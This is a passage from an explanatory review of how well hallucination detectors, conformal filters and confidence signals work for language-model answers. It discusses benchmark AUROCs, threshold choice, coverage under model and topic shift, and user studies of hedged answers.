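No method was best across all models and question formats. SteerConf ranked answers best for both Qwen models. The averaged "none of the above" prompt was best for DeepSeek-V3.2, and an averaged prompt that asks for two candidates was best for GPT-5-mini. On multiple-choice questions, SteerConf fell to 0.765 and semantic entropy to 0.692. Two methods designed for a fixed list of options scored highest on those questions, at about 0.86, and one of them has the model explain every option before weighing them.

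Extra replies can also make calibration worse. GPT-5-mini answered about 96% of the questions about passages correctly, and its stated confidence in a single reply had a calibration error of 0.01. Averaging over five replies raised the error to 0.11, because a few inconsistent replies pulled the confidence below the model's accuracy.

The choice of method matters less in practice than these rankings suggest. If scores follow a bell curve, 10% of correct answers are wrongly flagged, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, semantic entropy (0.761) would catch about 20 errors and SteerConf (0.826) about 26. With either method, about four in five flagged answers would be correct.

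### Tasks other than short questions

People also use models to summarise reports, write code and operate other software. OpenHalDet covers such tasks with 17 datasets and 16 detectors, all of which Li and colleagues ran on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for three text-only methods. SelfCheckGPT appears twice because it can compare texts by entailment or by the similarity of their words.

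| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | SelfCheckGPT, word similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| School mathematics | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Science theorems | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Tool use | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
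| Multilingual reading questions | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A detection method's performance on question answering is a poor guide to its performance on the other tasks. The two versions of SelfCheckGPT tie on question answering, but the version that compares by entailment does much better on retrieved documents and much worse on theorems and tool use.

Stated confidence did much worse here than in Wang and Zhang's tests, where the prompts were more elaborate and two of the models were more capable. Semantic entropy also did worse. A version that uses token probabilities averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on question answering, compared with 0.76 in Wang and Zhang's tests and 0.79 in the 2024 experiment. If scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.62 would catch only about a fifth of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. The questions, models and settings differ across these studies, so no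 single AUROC describes the method.

Even these scores may be too high. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the paper's main table is below 0.5, although dozens are barely above it. Detectors that rank answers no better than chance should score below 0.5 about half the time. The researchers may have reversed scores that ranked answers in the wrong order, which a deployer can do only with labelled answers.

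The labels are another weak point. GPT-4o-mini marked answers to every type of task, including code, as correct, hallucinated or abstaining. Li and colleagues left abstentions out of the scores, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as errors. The same detector could therefore score quite differently in the two studies if the model often abstains.

### Languages with less training text

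Llama 70B correctly names Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English or German, but gives wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a broader test of whether hallucination detectors also get worse in languages with less training text.

They translated thousands of factual questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into the other four languages, and added multiple-choice exam questions. Four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered both sets. The detectors were semantic entropy, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares wording, and a classifier trained on the models' activations.

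The models' accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' AUROC was often several times smaller, and in some cases AUROC was higher than in English. This is encouraging for developers who serve those languages, although the classifier, which users of closed models can't run, did better than the two sampling methods. The classifier also did poorly when the researchers trained it only on English and tested it on another language.

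However, a detector with the same AUROC in two languages can protect users of one language less well. The two services at the start of this section could be one app in English and Bengali. If 5% of the English answers and 40% of the Bengali answers are wrong, and the detector has the same AUROC and false-alarm rate in both languages, 3.1% of the unflagged English answers will be wrong, compared with 29% of the unflagged Bengali answers.

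The false-alarm rate may also change. Suppose all of a detector's scores are one standard deviation higher in Bengali than in English. Its AUROC within each language is still 0.79, but a threshold that flags 10% of correct English answers would flag 39% of correct Bengali ones.

Some uncertainty also comes from the labels. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. When they checked this rule by hand, it was correct in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in the other languages, where names have more possible spellings. Detectors might therefore do somewhat better in those languages than the scores suggest.

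### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, as Illingworth estimates for a figure in a paper, and a missed error wastes an hour. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2/60, or 3.3%.

For bell-curve scores, the odds that an answer is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\; e^{\,dx - d^2/2},$$

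where $\pi$ is the base rate and $x$ is the answer's score in standard deviations above the average right answer. With a base rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.79, the chance of an error passes 3.3% at $x \approx 0.20$. That threshold flags 42% of right answers, which sounds excessive, but it saves the most time.

| Policy for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
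| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 hours |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 33 hours |
| Flag 10% of right answers | 117 | 28 | 32 hours |
| Flag 42% of right answers | 441 | 9 | 23 hours |

The 10% false-alarm rate looks typical but saves barely any time compared with checking every answer. If 400 answers were wrong instead of 50, the same trade-off between missed errors and checking time would set the threshold so low that the detector flagged 98% of correct answers, and the user could simply check every answer without it.

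*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models got 2.5% of the grade-school science questions wrong, compared with 74% of the questions from Google searches and 93% of the TruthfulQA questions. Thresholds that work on one set of questions can therefore fail on another.

Cherif set thresholds on each type of question to maximise F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. Averaged over the six detectors, the thresholds from TruthfulQA had an F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA itself and 0.06 on the science questions. The second number is unreliable because it rests on five errors, but the first has a more basic problem. A rule that flags every answer has an F1 of

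$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi},$$

which for a base rate of 93% is 0.96. The detectors did worse than this rule, so an F1 of 0.85 tells a deployer nothing useful without the base rate.

A well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating hallucinations from correct answers. In HalluScan, semantic entropy had by far the lowest calibration error, 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Cherif got that AUROC only after reversing the scores, because the small models tested gave more varied answers when they were right than when they were wrong. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.688, had a calibration error of 0.390.

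A constant score equal to the overall base rate, about 57%, would have been perfectly calibrated on the pooled answers but badly miscalibrated on the science questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee calibration on any subgroup within it.

They also tested whether confidence scores behave like probabilities. They took questions that need two steps and gave the model the answer to the first. The remaining question can't be harder than the original, so confidence shouldn't fall. But confidence, measured as the share of 16 replies that agreed, fell on 31% of questions. With so few replies, chance probably explains some of these cases. The same score had an AUROC of 0.825 on short factual questions, so it could rank answers well without being a coherent probability.

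### What to report beside AUROC

A deployer who wants users to understand a detector's flags should also report:

- the base rate in the service's own traffic, and how many answers people checked to estimate it;
- the threshold, with the shares of right and wrong answers that the detector flags at that setting;
- the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of unflagged answers that are wrong;
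- the calibration error on the service's own answers, if the app shows users a probability;
- the same figures for each main task, language and subject;
- who or what marked the answers, how often people disagreed with those marks, and whether refusals counted as errors;
- the results of a simple alternative, such as answer length, on the same answers.

The studies above used benchmark questions, so a deployer has to get most of these figures from a trial on its own traffic. It can fix the threshold in advance, record the flags without showing them to users, and have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. Checking only flagged answers would show false alarms but not missed errors.

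The sample of unflagged answers has to be fairly large, because errors among them may be rare. In the service with a 5% base rate, 400 unflagged answers would contain about 13 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 2% and 5%. Checking all 400 answers would take about 13 hours at two minutes each.

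## Do the guarantees hold after deployment?

A trial on a service's own traffic shows how well a detector did on the answers that people checked. Conformal prediction extends the result to new answers if they are exchangeable with the checked ones. This requires that users keep asking the same kinds of questions and that the model, its settings and the facts stay the same. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average.

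### Averages and individual questions

An average can hide large differences, as the example of famous and obscure people showed. An overall rate of 90% can come from 97% on nine tenths of the questions and 27% on the rest.

A 90% guarantee for each question would serve users better, but no useful method can offer one without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs of this for numerical predictions. A method that offered this guarantee for every possible source of data would have to return intervals of infinite expected length, which are too wide to be useful.

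Similar reasoning applies to a filter that deletes doubtful claims. Suppose a user asks a question so specific that it appears in no labelled set. The model's answer could be entirely true or entirely false, and the labelled examples would be the same either way, so the filter can't distinguish the two cases. To leave no false claims 90% of the time when the answer is entirely false, the filter has to delete the whole answer at least 90% of the time. It would then delete an entirely true answer just as often. Most questions people type are new in this sense, so the filter would delete nearly everything.

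If similar questions have similar error rates, a large enough labelled set can give roughly the right coverage for each question. That assumption is hard to defend for factual questions, because changing one name can turn an easy question into an obscure one.

A more practical option is to give a guarantee for each group of questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès suggest grouping medical questions by health condition or by the source of the data. They also let the promised probability vary from answer to answer, because fixing it at 90% left very little of the original text.

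Setting a separate threshold for each group requires many labelled examples. Ten subjects in five languages make 50 groups, so 100 examples for each would mean 5,000 labelled answers. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) instead uses overlapping groups and requires the target to hold in each group as well as overall. A medical question in Bengali counts towards both the medical group and the Bengali group. This reduces the number of groups to 15, but the guarantee no longer applies specifically to medical questions in Bengali.

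A single threshold can also be too strict for easy groups and needlessly delete true claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines group guarantees with claim scores from several models and reports keeping substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods in high-stakes subjects. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* lets the threshold vary with features of the question, which made results more reliable within subgroups. These methods can correct much of the unevenness, but only across groups or features the developer included.

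### Changed settings and model versions

A developer may set a threshold and later run the same model at a different temperature, or store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how much such changes affect coverage. The paper tested eight small open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 mini and Mistral 7B. Each ran in 12 configurations, combining three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2).

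Every task had a fixed list of possible answers. The method scored each answer as 1 minus the model's probability for it, then returned all the answers that scored at or below the threshold. Coverage was the share of questions for which this set included the right answer.

In the main test, the deployed model always ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and the target coverage was 90%. The table shows average coverage across the eight models when the threshold came from the same configuration and when it came from one of the other 11. The last row is calculated from the results for each model.

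| Task | Same configuration | Other configurations, mean | Other configurations, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the right answer was missing from 36% of the sets on average, compared with the expected 10%, even though the weights and the questions stayed the same.

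Suppose, for example, that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8. The right answer's score, which is one minus its probability, is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps it in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.06 and its score rises to 0.94, so the same threshold excludes it.

A mismatch can also raise coverage. On DBpedia-14, thresholds from other configurations gave Qwen2.5-7B an average coverage of 94.6% when it ran at a temperature of 0.5. The average across all four running temperatures was 56.7%. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that would let a developer predict the effect.

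They conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause problems. Their averages don't show how much harm changing precision does alone, because nine of the 11 mismatched configurations in the main test also had a different temperature. The audit also covers only multiple-choice and classification tasks and uses a score based on token probabilities.

Filters for open-ended text probably have the same weakness if they score a claim by how many new answers repeat it. If a false claim has a 0.8 probability of appearing in each of five new answers, all five contain it 33% of the time. If a lower temperature raises that probability to 0.94, the figure rises to 73%, and many more false claims will pass a threshold set at the old temperature.

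A new version of a model has different weights, so it makes different errors. If a company replaces the model behind an API name without telling anyone, a threshold that developers set on the old model will still filter answers, but the guarantee no longer holds. Developers can't tell whether the error rate has gone up or down until somebody labels new answers. Pinning a dated version of the model avoids this for as long as the company keeps that version available.

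The closest evidence on a change of model comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* They filtered answers from Qwen3-4B using thresholds set on 50 labelled examples, which were either Qwen3-4B's own answers or GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand. With the GPT-4 thresholds, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods stayed above the target but deleted many more true claims, and the same methods behaved differently with two other models.

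Both the model and the labelling method differ in this comparison, because people labelled the GPT-4 answers and GPT-5 nano labelled the others. But a company that updates its model may well change its labelling process too.

### Changed questions

A coverage guarantee can fail when users start asking about a different subject, even if the model stays the same. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested this with exam questions in 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. They set a threshold for 90% coverage on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open-weight models. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models, more than half of the pairs fell short.

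If only part of the traffic changes, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is roughly the share of cases that has changed. Replacing 10% of them can lower coverage from 90% to 80% at worst. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound based on this distance and tests it on a model calibrated on grade-school mathematics with a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. This is weak reassurance, because the bound falls as the questions change, and coverage above it can still miss the 88% target. Lin and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate the distance in practice without the correct answers to the new questions.

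Their own remedy, DS-CP, gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new questions:

1. An embedding model converts the labelled prompts and a batch of new, unlabelled prompts into lists of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two batches apart. Its output gives each labelled example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which estimates how much more common such prompts are in the new traffic than in the labelled set.
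3. The developer picks the lowest threshold $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\, r_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_i w_i + \lambda\Bigr),$$

where $r_i$ is the threshold that example $i$ requires, $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ is the largest weight. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 90 of 100 labelled answers are about famous people and 10 are about obscure ones, but half of the new questions are about obscure people. Each famous example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each obscure one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 100 and $\lambda$ is 5, so for a 10% error rate, the examples whose required thresholds are at most $q$ must have a combined weight of at least 94.5. At most one obscure example can therefore have a required threshold above $q$. The ordinary rule allows any nine examples above $q$, even if all nine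 are obscure.

Reweighting also makes the 100 labelled answers less informative. They are worth about 36 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$.

In the tests on exam subjects, DS-CP raised the median coverage for all 16 models and helped most on the pairs where the ordinary threshold had done worst. It also returned somewhat larger answer sets. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new traffic and was tested only on multiple-choice questions.

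Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, applied a similar idea to hallucination detection. They set thresholds to flag a chosen share of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on an equal mix of trivia and grade-school mathematics, then varied the mix. With an ordinary threshold, the share flagged varied widely between mixes. It stayed much closer to the target when they weighted the labelled examples by similarity to each new question, a method that doesn't require a batch of new prompts.

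Reweighting assumes that the right answer to a given question, and the model's chance of getting it wrong, stay the same, so it can't help when a fact changes, as the number of countries using the euro did. People presumably asked about that number in the same words before and after the change, so a classifier that compares prompts would detect no difference and the threshold would stay the same.

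### Empty answers

A filter can also meet its target by deleting whole answers, because an empty answer contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore propose four measures to report alongside the usual one:

- the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left;
- non-vacuous factuality, the share of those non-empty answers that contain no false claims;
- sufficient correctness, the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question;
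- conditional sufficient correctness, the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering.

In the invented example, the filter cut the summary of Illingworth's paper to one true sentence, which named the authors and the subject. If the user had asked when the paper appeared, this answer would pass the first two measures and fail the third. If the full answer had given the right year and the filter had deleted it, the fourth measure would attribute the failure to the filter.

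Chen and colleagues gave each model reference material meant to be enough to answer the question, so an empty answer was a system failure rather than sensible caution. Every scoring method they compared on biographies kept only a limited share of the true claims at strict targets.

Rehman and Yeh (2026) show in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* how misleading the usual measure can be. Their system searches for documents up to three times per question, using the results of each search to write the next query. A model then answers from the documents, and a filter deletes claims with low scores. They took 60 questions from each of three collections, split each set into 30 for setting the filter's threshold and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

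With a 95% target, 97.2% of GPT-4o mini's filtered answers to HotpotQA questions met the standard. But only 10.8% of the answers still contained anything, and 78.5% of those were fully supported. Out of 100 questions, about 89 got an empty answer, eight got a supported one and three got one with at least one unsupported claim. (Eight out of 10.8 is 74%, not 78.5%. The paper probably averages the percentage over splits, each of which had only about three non-empty answers.)

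The table gives GPT-4o mini's results at two targets.

| Questions | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
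| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On the first two collections, the stricter target made the answers users would see slightly less reliable. The score may be the cause. It multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product over all the documents. A claim with the wrong year can be almost as similar to a document as the correct claim, so the highest-scoring claims aren't necessarily the most accurate.

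The small labelled set made this problem worse. With 30 examples and a 95% target, the conformal rule uses the highest of the 30 required thresholds, which gives an expected rate of 30/31, or 96.8%. A larger set would allow a slightly more lenient threshold and probably leave fewer answers empty.

Llama 3.1 8B did better at the 95% target. Between 22% and 51% of its answers were non-empty, and at least 90% of those were fully supported. In both cases, however, the model that wrote the answers also labeled which claims were supported, so these figures may be too high.

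### What the repairs cost

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that most of these failures come from using an old threshold in new conditions, and that a developer can recalibrate it. Recalibrating restores the guarantee if the new labelled examples match the new traffic. Checking 100 biographies of about seven claims each, at two minutes per claim, takes around 23 hours, and the developer must repeat this after every important change. Until the new labels are ready, users either rely on the old threshold or go without answers.

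Setting a new threshold can also leave more answers with no claims. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in their test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. When false replacements made up a quarter of the claims in the test answers, adding the same proportion to the labelled examples restored the target share. But considerably more answers were left empty, because the scores couldn't separate the false replacements from true claims. When they underestimated the problem and replaced only 10% of the claims in the labelled examples, the share of error-free answers still fell far short of the target.

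A second option is to prepare for the worst case. Doula and Mühlhäuser set a threshold for each of the 12 configurations and used the highest, which keeps the most options in the set. This guarantees the target coverage for every configuration on the list, and in their tests it restored coverage in nearly all cases. But it also makes the sets larger, most clearly when the deployed model runs at a range of temperatures. At 4-bit precision, averaged over the four temperatures and eight models, the sets for MMLU-Pro grew from 7.1 options to 8.9 out of at most ten, which is too many to be much use as an answer. The sets for CommonsenseQA grew from 2.0 to 3.8 out of five. Wang and colleagues also found severe over-coverage when they used a worst-case threshold for image classification. Another limitation is that no list of configurations can include a model that the company hasn't released yet.

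Chen and colleagues, as well as Rehman and Yeh, recommend reporting how much text remains after filtering alongside how often it is free of errors. The non-empty rate and the share of claims kept are easy to measure because neither needs labels. Sufficient correctness takes more work because somebody has to judge whether each response still answers the question. Reporting these measures would stop a provider from advertising a 97.2% error-free rate without mentioning that nine in ten answers are empty, though it wouldn't improve the answers themselves.

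A provider could instead limit errors among the answers it shows, as Dong and Shinnou do. Empty answers then can't help the provider meet its target, but it needs enough non-empty labelled answers to support the claim. If 10.8% of 30 labelled answers are non-empty, the provider has about three. Even if all three were correct, the simple formula Dong and Shinnou give would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 71%, with 95% confidence, so their method would classify a 5% target as unattainable.

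## Do people judge answers better when they see a reliability signal?

A detector that ranks answers well helps readers only if they notice its signal, understand it and act on it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses a common test called appropriate reliance, under which people should follow the AI when it is right and their own judgment when it is wrong. By that test, a signal helps if readers accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Lower trust isn't enough, because a reader who doubts everything rejects right answers along with wrong ones.

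The result also depends on the base rate. Suppose readers of yes-or-no answers accept a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves them with the right one, so if a share $\pi$ of the model's answers is wrong, the share of readers' final answers that are right is

$$(1-\pi)\,a + \pi\,(1-b).$$

If a warning lowers both $a$ and $b$ by 10 percentage points, readers' accuracy stays the same when half of the model's answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, it falls by 9 points. Most of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong about half the time, which gives researchers plenty of errors to study. It also makes any signal that spreads doubt look better than it would in a service where errors are rare. (Real users can also look an answer up instead of rejecting it, which costs them time but not accuracy.)

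### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Without a reliability signal, people are poor at telling which answers to believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from language models, with explanations but without the models' own probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

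| Model | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the exam questions they also overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of explanations. Each response began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer. Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones; their AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when there was no explanation.

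To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. For all three models, readers' estimates in these trials were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

The participants' decisions did not improve. In the exam tests, they also chose an answer to each question, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had learned which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them. A signal of doubt is therefore much more useful to someone who can consult a source.

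### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study at the University of Copenhagen and Meta. They first interviewed eight regular AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs for confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confident" differently. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

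How people interpret a reliability score affects their behaviour. Someone who reads "85%" as the chance that an answer is right expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong, while someone who reads it as proof that the answer has been checked may not expect any errors.

The next study surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Most searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. The least common methods were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots, which are the checks that black-box detectors automate. Respondents most wanted to be told when confidence was low for answers about health (79%), law (77%) and finance (72%).

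The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

Warren and colleagues showed some participants no reliability signal and others a label ("high" or "low" confidence), the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. They assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

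The table gives the main effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The second value is calculated from the reported averages.

| Comparison | Rating | $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer rather than wrong one | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| High confidence rather than low | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.17 |
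| Confidence label rather than percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons rather than percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Right answer rather than wrong one | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

In the first two rows, right answers scored 0.15 points higher for accuracy than wrong ones, and answers with a high-confidence signal scored 0.15 points higher than those with a low-confidence one. The signal carried no information, yet it affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. If ratings follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, even lower than in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

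The confidence signals didn't make people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers had assigned the signals at random. If the signals had tracked correctness and people had responded to them the same way, their judgments would have improved slightly. No display significantly changed perceived accuracy or trust compared with showing no signal.

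Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust or overall impression. The researchers take this as a sign that accuracy matters most to users. But the result is weak evidence of whether a signal works, because the signal is for people who don't yet know whether the answer is right.

Trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence signal (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points), and wrong answers marked as high-confidence caused the sharpest falls. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may be safer, but to make signals more cautious, a developer has to mark more correct answers as doubtful.

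People trusted the medical answers least, whichever display they saw. The paper also suggests that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical questions, but its test for such a difference in perceived accuracy was not significant. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated a static picture and didn't have to make any decisions, so they had little reason to study the signal or open a source.

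### Hedges in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions by asking 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges, the second saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…") on half.

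| Group | Accepted right AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

(The last row shows how often people without the AI reached the same answers on their own. The overall figures come from a separate statistical model, so they aren't exact averages of the first two columns.)

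When the AI hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure"), people accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of people who saw unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") didn't produce a significant gain, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. People without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it. Nearly all of them searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

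Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so comparing hedged and unhedged answers shows the effect of the wording alone. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% and of right answers from 95% to 83%. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48% and of right answers from about 93% to 89%.

These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if an app hedged the answers that a detector flags. In the earlier bell-curve example, the detector flagged 22 wrong answers and 95 right ones in the service where 50 of 1,000 were wrong. If all of these answers carried impersonal hedges, readers would reject about three more wrong answers and 11 more right ones, so the hedges would do harm. In the service with 400 wrong answers, the detector flagged 178 wrong answers and 60 right ones. The same hedges would help there, because readers would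 reject about 27 more wrong answers and seven more right ones. People might react differently to a more accurate system, and a hedge can also lead them to check an answer instead of rejecting it. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Hedging some answers did not, on average, make people accept more of the unhedged wrong ones, though some people might take a missing hedge as a sign of approval. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". People accepted unhedged wrong answers 67% of the time both in the group with impersonal hedges and in the group that never saw a hedge, and 56% of the time in the group with first-person hedges. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made people more careful with the rest.

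Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases in a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
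| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 points, which few writers would expect. The hedges in the medical experiment had a far weaker effect than "I'm not sure, maybe it's" did here, probably because they came at the start of long, fluent answers whose detail and links also influenced readers.

### Scores, highlights and warnings

Numerical confidence scores showed some promise before chatbots. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested them with 72 people and a model that made simple predictions and was right 75% of the time. People trusted the model more when it showed confidence above 80% and seemed to trust it less below 60%. Without the scores, they trusted it about equally in every case.

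A test with language-model answers was less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlights on words the model had given low probabilities.

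| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Overall accuracy was slightly lower with every display than with no display, but none of the differences was significant. The study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

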